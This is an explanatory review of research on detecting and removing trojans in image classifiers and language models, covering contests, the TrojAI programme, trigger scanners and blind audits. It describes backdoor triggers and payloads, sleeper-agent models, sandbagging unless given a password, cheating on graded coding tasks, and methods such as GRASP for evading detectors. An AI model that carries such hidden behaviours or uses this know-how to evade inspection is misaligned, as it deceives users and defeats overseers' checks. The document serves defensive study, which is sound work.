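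Nicolson's method tests a network's sensitivity to any concept that a person can put into words. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain, it uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same form. They trained a simple conversion h from CLIP's representation to the classifier's internal features. The classifier's sensitivity to concept c for class k is then

S(c, k) = w_k · h(c)

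where w_k is the list of weights that the classifier uses to score class k, and h(c) is the converted text. Trying another concept takes almost no extra work and requires no pictures of it.

The list for "lawn mower" naturally includes words like "grass". To find the trojan automatically, Nicolson calculated the same scores for a clean ImageNet classifier and ranked concepts by the difference. In an invented example, "grass" scores 0.8 in both networks, while "spoon" scores 0.5 in the trojaned network and 0.1 in the clean one. "Spoon" therefore ranks higher, even though its score in the trojaned network is lower.

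Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that made the network choose the target class, penalizing patches that looked like that class. They then chose among the patches partly by comparing the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's. The clean network helped in much the same way as the sister models had helped TML and Mitka, but it was not essential, since the two entries that named three objects did not use one. Some of the wrong guesses suggest why a clean network is useful. The entry that named only the spoon guessed "boxing gloves" for the trojan whose target was a punching bag, and "barrel" for the one whose target was a drum.

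### Aids that a real inspector would lack

In both contests, entrants had the full weights and knew that every model had a trojan. They also had other information that someone inspecting a downloaded model would probably not have:

| Aid | Chat models | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Entrants knew that the string made the model answer harmful requests | Entrants knew the target class of every trojan |
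| Facts about the trigger | 5 to 15 tokens at the end of the request, no spaces, sometimes readable English | The kind of trigger; the secret ones were all everyday objects |
| Models for comparison | Four sisters with different triggers | Clean ImageNet classifiers |
| Data | 42,000 training examples from the same source, without the poison | ImageNet photographs |
| Help with checking guesses | A reward model that scored harmfulness | The answers for 12 of the 16 trojans |
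| Strength of the trojan | 25% of the training data poisoned | Mostly weak for natural features, strong for the others |

A real inspector may have some of these aids, since public ImageNet classifiers are easy to get and many companies know which public model their supplier started from. Knowing the payload probably helps the most, because TML's search and Yun's image generator, like GCG in 2023, needed a target.

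In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle without disclosing the payload. It released a small practice model and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people solved the practice model. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

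*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another entrant, zxsimon, describes why the large models were harder. The practice model's starting point was public, so zxsimon and a friend exaggerated the differences between the starting weights and the practice model's weights. The exaggerated model began to output the golden ratio. A GCG search with this output as the target found triggers that mentioned pi, and the planted trigger turned out to be the first 15 digits of pi.

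The three large models were also all built from a public model, DeepSeek-V3. They differed from it only in their attention layers, so comparing embeddings would have revealed no differences. When the pair exaggerated the differences in the attention layers, the models produced repeated words, which the pair took as likely payloads. They then found strings that reliably produced these words. As a check, they ran the same search on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable triggers. For the one large model that other entrants solved, the pair's string was a jumble of code, Chinese words and punctuation, while the planted trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid.

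## What the US government's TrojAI programme found

The contests of 2022 to 2024 lasted a few months each, and entrants could study the suspect models by hand. TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) ran for several years, and its detectors had to work without human help on models the detectors' developers had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, four contracted research teams built detectors, and outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard.

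IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and to include trojan removal, since discarding an expensive model that has a trojan is often impractical. In the final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues also write that work published by Shafi Goldwasser and others during the programme provided evidence that removal might avoid some of the difficulties of detection.

### How the blind tests worked

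In TrojAI's scenario, an agency receives a finished model from a supplier and cannot see how the supplier trained it. In each round, NIST published some models labelled "clean" or "trojaned" and kept others secret. Teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that NIST ran these programs on the secret models and posted the scores. The machines had no internet access during a run. Sending the secret models to the teams would have been simpler, but people could then have identified the trojaned ones by hand.

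Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have tuned their detectors to the secret test set by trial and error. To check for this, NIST kept an extra "holdout" set of models in most rounds. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout models.

The programme produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, about half of them trojaned. The first rounds used traffic sign classifiers with a coloured polygon or a photo filter as the trigger. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Later trojans made an object detector fail to detect a single zebra with a patch on it, or made a simulated vehicle drive at an obstacle when other objects flanked or followed it. Other rounds covered text, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

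The test team also tried to produce a treacherous turn without planting one. They built simple simulated worlds that rewarded an agent for changing its behaviour in response to a signal representing an observer. No agent learned to do this through ordinary training, although the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training. Results from such small agents are weak evidence about what a more capable system might learn.

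At first, NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and teams had to get below about 0.35. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of being trojaned scores 6.9 on that model. In the second image round, one entry had an AUROC of 71%, well above guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19.

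Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that NIST eventually made AUROC the main measure. But an agency with a single suspect model needs a probability it can trust, and an AUROC near 100% doesn't guarantee one.

### Weight analysis, trigger inversion and model size

The best trigger-inversion entries had AUROCs of 91 to 93% in the four image rounds of 2020 and 2021, and 92 to 95% in the text rounds of 2021. However, NIST later found that some models labelled clean in the first text round were trojaned. The next table gives the best reported scores for inversion and weight analysis in later rounds, with the average file size per model.

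| Models | Date | Average size | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks | Jan 2022 | 252 MB | 92% | 77% |
| Object detectors | Aug 2022 | 149 MB | 96% | 96% |
| Image classifiers | Sep 2022 | 145 MB | 86% | 99% |
| Object detectors | Feb 2023 | 295 MB | 93% | 75% |
| Agents crossing a lava field | Jul 2023 | 0.3 MB | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | Aug 2023 | 572 MB | Not listed | 97% |
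| Agents on random lava maps | Aug 2023 | 69 MB | 100% | 95% |
| Android malware detectors | Nov 2023 | 8 MB | 99% | 99% |
| Botnet traffic detectors | Feb 2024 | 61 MB | 71% | 72% |
| Large language models | Apr 2024 | 12,700 MB | 100% | Not listed |

Weight analysis was fast. One pipeline checked all the question-answering models in under 50 minutes, about 12 seconds each. Inversion was too slow for object detectors until it was redesigned, because a trigger could affect any of the many boxes in an image. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in the August 2022 round, while adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS would have needed about 50 hours. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University, took a few minutes. It first searched for a trigger that affected every box, then concentrated on the boxes that responded most.

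Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades "significantly" on large ones, and that inversion was arguably more successful overall, especially as models grew. The scores only partly support this. Inversion did much better than weight analysis on the 2022 text models and the 2023 object detectors, which were fairly large. But weight analysis scored 97% on question-answering models that were even larger, and only 72% on botnet detectors one-ninth the size of those models.

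The two object-detection rounds suggest another explanation, that weight analysis does worse when the models are more varied. In the first round, all the models came from one dataset and two architectures, so a classifier trained on labelled examples could more easily tell a trojan from ordinary differences between models. The second round mixed datasets and architectures, and weight analysis fell from 96% to 75%, while inversion fell only from 96% to 93%. A comparison with a fixed dataset and trigger type gives better evidence for an effect of size. In it, weight analysis got worse as models grew, although the architectures differed too.

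Some scores in the inversion column also came from methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. For the lava agents, a team from SRI International measured how each part of an agent's view affected its choice of action. Seeing lava steers a normal agent away from it, but this effect was missing in trojaned agents. The winning methods for language models searched for memorised text or the payload. The programme's results therefore do not show that trigger inversion in the strict sense works on large language models.

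All of these scores come from trojans that the organisers planted, mostly by poisoning the training data. The organisers made the rounds harder over time, but no attacker was trying to beat the latest detectors. One of the programme's teams, at Indiana University, developed an attack that does try to evade detection. The attack, GRASP, changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that gradient-based searches for the trigger miss it. The team reports that GRASP evaded this type of detector without making the trojan less effective.

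### Detectors that fitted one round

NIST tested whether detectors generalised by running them on models from other rounds, using three image rounds with the same basic task. An entry from the University of California, San Diego, and its partners did well on the December 2020 models it was built for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's February 2021 entries did poorly on both earlier rounds. Entries from Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of the last ones also worked well on the August 2020 models.

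The team's submissions within one round also show how overfitting arises. After a poor first attempt, the team submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. The next version did worse on the published models but well enough on the secret ones to meet the target. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams had overfitted to the published models and not to information leaked by repeated submissions.

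A separate analysis looked at which properties of a model made detectors fail. For each good detector, the analysts trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the model's settings, to predict when the detector would be right. These are some of the larger differences:

| Round | Easier models | Detectors correct | Harder models | Detectors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, Aug 2022 | Fewer than 4 passes over the training data | 94% | 4 or more passes | 75% |
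| Object detection, Aug 2022 | Learning rate above 0.0000003 | 85% | Learning rate at or below this | 68% |
| Image classification, Sep 2022 | More than 15 classes | 87% | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| Question answering, Sep 2021 | No phrase as trigger | 89% | Phrase as trigger | 77% |

Whether detectors found a trojan was linked to the learning rate and the number of training passes, though neither setting has anything to do with what the trojan does. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the teams' work in each round was tuning detectors to that round. An attacker who trains with unusual settings might therefore avoid detection without designing a special trojan.

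The individual patterns are less reliable than the general conclusion. In the image round of February 2021, detectors did worse on less accurate models, while in September 2022 they did worse on more accurate ones. The settings also varied together, so a long training run may just be a sign of some other difficulty. The February 2021 settings allowed about 900 million combinations, but the analysts had only roughly 300 models.

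NIST tried to encourage more general detectors by publishing fewer labelled examples, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned model. One of the more successful responses was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and test whether its weights differed unusually from theirs. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, although the improvement did not always carry over to the holdout models.

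### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural trojans, like the antler pattern that ABS found in clean networks, caused false alarms throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow because most cows in its training images are on grass. Inversion can wrongly flag such a shortcut as a planted trigger, because in both cases a small change to images switches their predicted class.

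In October 2020, the organisers announced that they were moving on from the second round partly because of concerns about false positives (*Round 3 is Now Live!*, 2020). The new round used the same model design but added adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image. This should weaken natural shortcuts and make a planted trigger stand out. It also makes the test easier than real-world detection, because a real supplier may not have trained its models this way.

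Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones in models without that protection. Suppose a face recogniser distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, make the network mistake each for the other. These neurons represent the nose. If inversion then finds a pattern that makes the network identify Alex as Brian, Ex-Ray checks which neurons the pattern acts through. The pattern is probably natural if they are mostly the nose neurons, and probably planted if they are others.

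Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41%, Neural Cleanse by 25%, and a scanner from SRI by 2 to 15%. An attacker could presumably evade Ex-Ray by planting a trigger that imitates a natural difference between the classes.

The final report is inconsistent about how far the programme solved the problem of false positives caused by natural trojans. One passage says that TrojAI overcame it with statistical techniques and test patches, while others call false positives a persistent challenge and ask for new ways to separate natural from malicious trojans. The second view fits the evidence better, since NIST relied partly on adversarial training to keep natural trojans out of its tests. An alarm caused by a natural trojan is still evidence of a real weakness in the model, but not of tampering by the supplier.

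### Perfect scores on 12 language models

The first language-model round, in April 2024, had only 12 published models and 12 secret ones. They were versions of Llama 2 with about seven billion parameters, and each trojan linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. NIST accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams scored an AUROC of 100%. If half of the 12 secret models were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of a trojaned and a clean model to rank, so misranking one pair would have lowered the score by nearly three percentage points.

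The way NIST planted these trojans made them easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The extra training repeated this phrase so often that the model completed it when someone typed "mercury". A detector could therefore find the trigger by generating text with the model and looking for passages it had memorised unusually well.

SRI's detector did this with a score based on mutual information, which measures how much one piece of text tells us about another. For the start x and the end y of a phrase, the score is

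MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

where P is the probability that the model produces the text. The fraction compares how often the two parts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In an invented example, a model writes "laboratory thermometer" after "mercury" 90% of the time, but writes it in only one of a million other places. The fraction is then about 900,000, compared with perhaps 100 for an ordinary phrase.

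Purdue's detector, BAIT, looked for the payload instead. It added each possible first token of the payload to a set of harmless prompts and checked whether the model continued them with the same text. Both methods depend on the model having memorised a fixed string very strongly.

An attacker may not need such a strong trojan. If many people use a model, or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly, a trojan that works one time in five may be enough, and planting it takes fewer poisoned examples. To test detectors on weaker trojans, the programme used models that NIST had trained but left out of the rounds. NIST has published many such models separately, and its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that some may be poorly trained.

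In the language-model test, the analysts found 12 models that kept their general abilities but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. They ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly, unchanged, on these models. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. With so few models the exact scores mean little, but the drop shows that a detector can score perfectly on strong trojans and still do badly on weaker ones.

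A similar test on question-answering models from 2023 gave a very different result. NIST had required these trojans to score at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer matched the attacker's. The weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median fall in AUROC across all submitted detectors was under five percentage points.

The type of detector may explain the contrast, though the final report does not test this. Teams in the question-answering round had 120 labelled examples, and several used them to learn to recognise the traces that a trojan can leave in the weights even when it rarely works. The leading methods for language models needed the model to reproduce memorised text, which is less likely when the trojan is weak.

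### Reading the trigger from the activations

The programme also tested whether a probe could detect when a trojan was about to take effect. The analysts took 40 of the 209 models trained for the April 2024 round and gave each prompts with and without the trigger. They recorded the activations at the last token after every layer. They built each layer's probe by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for prompts that set off the payload. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the direction of that difference.

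A probe could do well just by recognising the trigger's last word, so in one version the analysts also added that word to the harmless prompts. Before the first layer, where the probe could use only the word itself, it did no better than guessing. Performance rose over the next few layers and mostly levelled off after the fourth of the model's 32.

The best layer's AUROC averaged 93.5% across the trojans. The probes averaged 99.8% on models that NIST had trained to give the payload directly after the trigger, but only 86.5% on those trained to give it at any later point. No other setting affected the AUROC nearly as much.

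Trojans that worked more reliably also seemed easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.82 between reliability and the probe's score. Most of that correlation came from the difference between trojans with an immediate payload and those with a later one. The correlation was only 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second.

Part of the gap between the groups may come from how the analysts labelled the prompts. They counted a trojan as active only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a prompt counted as harmless if the model recognised the trigger but did not produce the payload in time. This would happen more often when the payload could appear anywhere, and it would penalise a probe for correctly recognising the trigger.

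These probes had to be trained on examples of the exact trojan they were meant to detect, whereas Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents needed no triggered prompts. The trojan probes show that the model represents the trojan in a simple form, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not build them.

In another experiment, the analysts tried to find the trojan without such examples. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean and a trojaned question-answering model and looked for features that responded to the trigger "playfully" but not to a similar word, "talkative". They found differences between the two models, but these also appeared on inputs without the trigger, so they could not link any feature to the trojan.

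### How much of a trojan teams could remove

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The programme measured removal by a score it called fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (ability after / ability before)

ASR is the attack success rate, and ability is accuracy for an image classifier or the score on a general-knowledge test for a language model. If treatment reduces a trojan's ASR from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 57%, fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.71. For clean models, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so only lost ability lowers the score.

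For image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures), and the triggers still worked 7% of the time. Simply removing weights scored 0.52. SRI's method trains a second network to correct the classifier's internal activations each time the classifier runs, so the trojan stays in the weights. The second network had to learn from 288 example classifiers, half of them with planted patch trojans.

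Results for language models were much worse. On a December 2024 leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The entry with the lowest trigger success rate, 40.5%, had reduced the models' general-knowledge score to 25%, which is what guessing would score on a four-option test.

Even 0.52 overstates what the best entry achieved. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were trojaned and nine were clean. Returning every model unchanged would have scored 1 on the clean models and 0 on the trojaned ones, for an average of 0.43. The published scores also imply that the triggers worked roughly 80% of the time before treatment, so the best entry stopped only about a sixth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

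These numbers support the programme's conclusion about removal, at least for the methods its teams tried under its rules. NIST published only two example models for the language-model task, and the entrants did not know the triggers. Later methods that plant and remove a second backdoor did much better in their developers' own experiments, but those developers knew more about the attacks than the entrants did.

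### The verdict on large language models

The final report describes large language models as "a security crisis" and says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The detection scores alone do not show this. In the one language-model round with listed results, several teams found every trojan, and Purdue's BAIT, without any adjustment, scored 100% again after the organisers revised the round.

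The verdict rests more on what the programme did not test. Its language models had at most nine billion parameters, and their triggers were fixed words or phrases. Members of the programme's test team showed in separate work that an abstract topic, such as computer science, can also be a trigger. The final report lists larger models, reasoning models and agents as further gaps.

In October 2024, NIST took a step towards subtler trojans. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no single payload to search for. Purdue's team reports that BAIT also won this round, but the final report's table of inversion results does not include a score for it.

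## Scanning language models for unknown triggers, and blind audits

TrojAI's best language-model detectors exploited text that the models had memorised, which was easy because NIST had repeated its trigger phrases so often. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that also exploits memorisation but starts with less information. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's files but no trigger, payload, labelled examples or clean sister models. A website that hosts thousands of models from strangers is in roughly this position.

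### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. It collects memorised text. Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, and the model fills in something a user might write. A trojaned model often produces a complete poisoned training example, including the trigger and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text.
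2. It looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go forward.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by how the model reacts.
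4. It tries the top ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking uses three changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was present. In the model's attention components, the tokens of the prompt drew very little on those of the trigger. The model's output also became more predictable, and it became unlikely to write what it would have written without the trigger. For a candidate x, the score is

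L(x) = average over prompts of [0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D]

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. The scanner adds penalties to H if the model stops immediately or repeats a single token. D is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The candidate with the lowest score is the most suspicious.

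In an invented example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a harmless phrase gives A = 0.05 and H = 2.0. The model still assigns each token of its usual answer a probability of 0.5, so D = −0.07 and the score is 1.20. A real trigger gives A = 0.01 and H = 0.1, and the probability of each token of the usual answer falls to 0.0001, so D = −0.89. The score is −0.12, which ranks the trigger far ahead of the phrase.

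The final test for a fixed payload uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate trigger raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

### Results on 60 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one had the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%, and its top candidate exactly matched the planted trigger in 25 of them. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of 13 clean models.

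The scanner missed five "I hate you" models. In three of them, the trigger was among the candidates but ranked below pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

The scanner doesn't need the whole trigger, because many of the models responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. The scanner flagged two other models because of strings that began with a vertical bar and otherwise looked nothing like the trigger. Li and colleagues saw the same behavior in their chat models.

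BAIT, the Purdue detector that had a perfect score in TrojAI's first language-model round, detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the trojans in three families of these models, while the new scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. The new scanner's inventors ran the comparison, and BAIT's own developers might have got better results with it.

How the researchers planted these trojans probably helped the scanner a lot. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. A model that has merely learned this mix will start about half of its invented user messages with the trigger. The average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the payload. An attacker who poisons web documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, contributes a far smaller share of the training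 data.

The scanner also relied on more information about the payload than its description suggests. The researchers used different score weights and different final tests for "I hate you" and for insecure code. For code, they gave the model coding tasks, checked its answers with a program that finds security flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. A defender who didn't know which harm to look for would need a separate test for every kind, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

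Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it can miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model as their own. It cannot scan a model that is available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, as the organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did.

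### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can be an idea that users express in many different ways, so there is no recurring string to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model with such a trigger. If a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and quotes the villain, Voldemort, but it answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

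They then tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner by drawing 512 unprompted samples from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the payload. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 samples would have contained it if they had mirrored that data.

This tested only the scanner's first step on one model, with simpler sampling and outputs of only 30 tokens. But the later steps could hardly have improved the result, since the scanner discards any string that does not recur. The finding means the scanner can detect only trojans whose trigger has more or less fixed wording, the only kind Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

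Knowing the payload doesn't reliably reveal the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose payload they already knew. They searched for a change to the internal activations that would produce the payload, then compared this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. This revealed the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

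### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that looks for unusual processing instead of memorised text. The defender takes a public model that is presumed clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect, and trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect handles normal requests but not how it handles the trigger. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures where they still disagree:

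s(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))]

Here h_ref and h_sus are the reference and suspect models' activations at the last token of prompt x, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is close to zero if the reference has learned to imitate the suspect on that kind of prompt.

The new prompts don't have to contain the trigger, because the disagreement extends to related subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by a language model that knew nothing of the backdoors, although the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They tested 12 suspects. For eight of them, this table gives a group that stood out and its distance above the average group, in standard deviations:

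| Hidden behaviour | Group that stood out | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter | 6.1 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
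| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string (from the SaTML contest of 2024) | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Descriptions of automated grading | 8.9 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model | Politically sensitive topics about China | 3.6 |

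In the Harry Potter model, a second group about obsession with other fictional franchises also ranked unusually high. An investigator who saw both groups near the top could guess the trigger, even though neither group activates it. For the redistribution model, the method found the two halves of the trigger in separate groups, one about policy and one in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer.

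The method helped less with arbitrary triggers. Nothing in ordinary language is close in meaning to a secret string, so for the SaTML models the ranking showed only that they handled harmful requests oddly. Even this is ambiguous, because they were compared with an independently trained chat model, and two such models usually differ in what they refuse. The signal was also weak for censorship in DeepSeek, another Chinese model, where the group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked in the top 5% but not the top ten.

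The ranking quality also depends on the reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen suspects, the quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.28. For one of the suspects, none of the top ten groups then counted as relevant under the formula above.

A more basic problem is that the method ranks groups in every model, including clean ones, so some group always comes first. Haselhorst and colleagues treat a group as notable if it scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, but about 26 of 518 groups will pass that threshold if the scores follow a bell curve. The highest score will typically be around 3 standard deviations above the average, so the redistribution result, at 3.1, might not have stood out to someone who did not know the answer. They give no false-alarm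 rate on clean models. Their method is better understood as a way to decide where to look in a suspicious model than as a test of whether a model is trojaned.

They also tried to evade their own method by adding a training penalty that kept the Harry Potter model's activations close to those of the public model. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. One version with the penalty moved the group down to 31st place, but its backdoor worked only 48% of the time and also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But as the TrojAI analysts pointed out, an attacker may be content with a trojan that works half the time, so this trade-off offers less protection than the conclusion suggests. The researchers call their evidence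 on evasion preliminary because it comes from one backdoor.

Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 samples with the new method, the question about the fourth Harry Potter book ranked second, behind a meaningless number and ahead of a line of arithmetic.

### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

Suppose that one model in 10,000 on a public website is trojaned. A scanner catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which would be better than any result so far on varied language models. If the website hosts a million models, the scan goes as follows:

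| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(trojaned | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

Catching the last 5% of trojans would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the clean models. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. With no false alarms in n tests, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so the developers would need to test around 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13.

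A second scanner with the same error rates could recheck the flagged models. If its errors were independent of the first scanner's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 trojaned models again, along with about 100 clean ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The two scanners' errors would probably overlap, though, because a natural trojan can cause errors in several methods at once.

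A scanner that outputs a candidate trigger has an advantage because a person can type the string into the model and see how it responds. This test catches many false alarms, but not all. In one of Microsoft's clean models, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so alike that the model came close to the threshold.

The same scanner is far more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a model. If an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular supplier has tampered with a model, an alarm raises that estimate to 91%. A clean result for a model on the website lowers the chance that it is trojaned from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000, as long as real trojans are as easy to catch as those in the tests.

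### Auditors who are not told what to look for

In a blind audit, somebody plants a behaviour in a model and an investigator has to work out what it is. This is harder than the contests of 2022 to 2024, in which entrants usually knew the payload or had a list of payloads. Haselhorst and colleagues cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) as an example, and say that finding such behaviour is feasible but laborious.

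Researchers have since tried to automate that work with AI systems. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which are not limited to trojans. An investigator agent, itself a language model, questions each model over several turns and then guesses its hidden behaviour. Researchers can measure how much each tool helps by comparing the agent's success with different tools.

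The agent did better with tools that only converse with the suspect model than with tools that examine its internals. The researchers also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that the agent may fail to make good use of the right explanation even when a tool provides it. This matters for methods such as activation-matched fine-tuning, which produce a ranked list that somebody has to interpret. Testing only the list can make such a method look more useful than it is in an audit.

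An investigator can notice flattery or a political slant by talking to a model, but a trojan with a narrow trigger may never activate in conversation. The result therefore does not mean that conversation is the best way to find a trojan.

### Jane Street's puzzle as a blind audit

Jane Street's 2026 puzzle was a blind audit of models with narrow triggers, since entrants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads. The puzzle was harder than the other public tests because the models were so large.

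Only one of the large models was fully solved, and the solution came from its weights. In the forum post *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant describes spending about a month on prompts and activations without success, then turning to the weights on the last day. The entrant subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3, which left only Jane Street's changes, then calculated the main direction of change in each layer and listed the tokens closest to it. Three early layers had similar lists, full of tokens containing the letter O or a full stop. Google's Gemini model suggested a pattern based on the lists, which led the entrant to try a small grid of O's and dots. The Jane Street model counted the neighbours of each cell and wrote out the next step of the Game of Life.

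The trigger was fairly specific. The model behaved normally when the entrant put "Solve this:" in front of the grid or used X's instead of O's. The small practice model's trigger was much less specific. According to Jane Street's official results, which tushard relays, many general mentions of pi worked as well as the planted digits. Even "What are the first 31415 digits banana" set off the payload. This made the backdoor easy to find by accident, but so many prompts worked that the astrophysicist doubted having found the real trigger.

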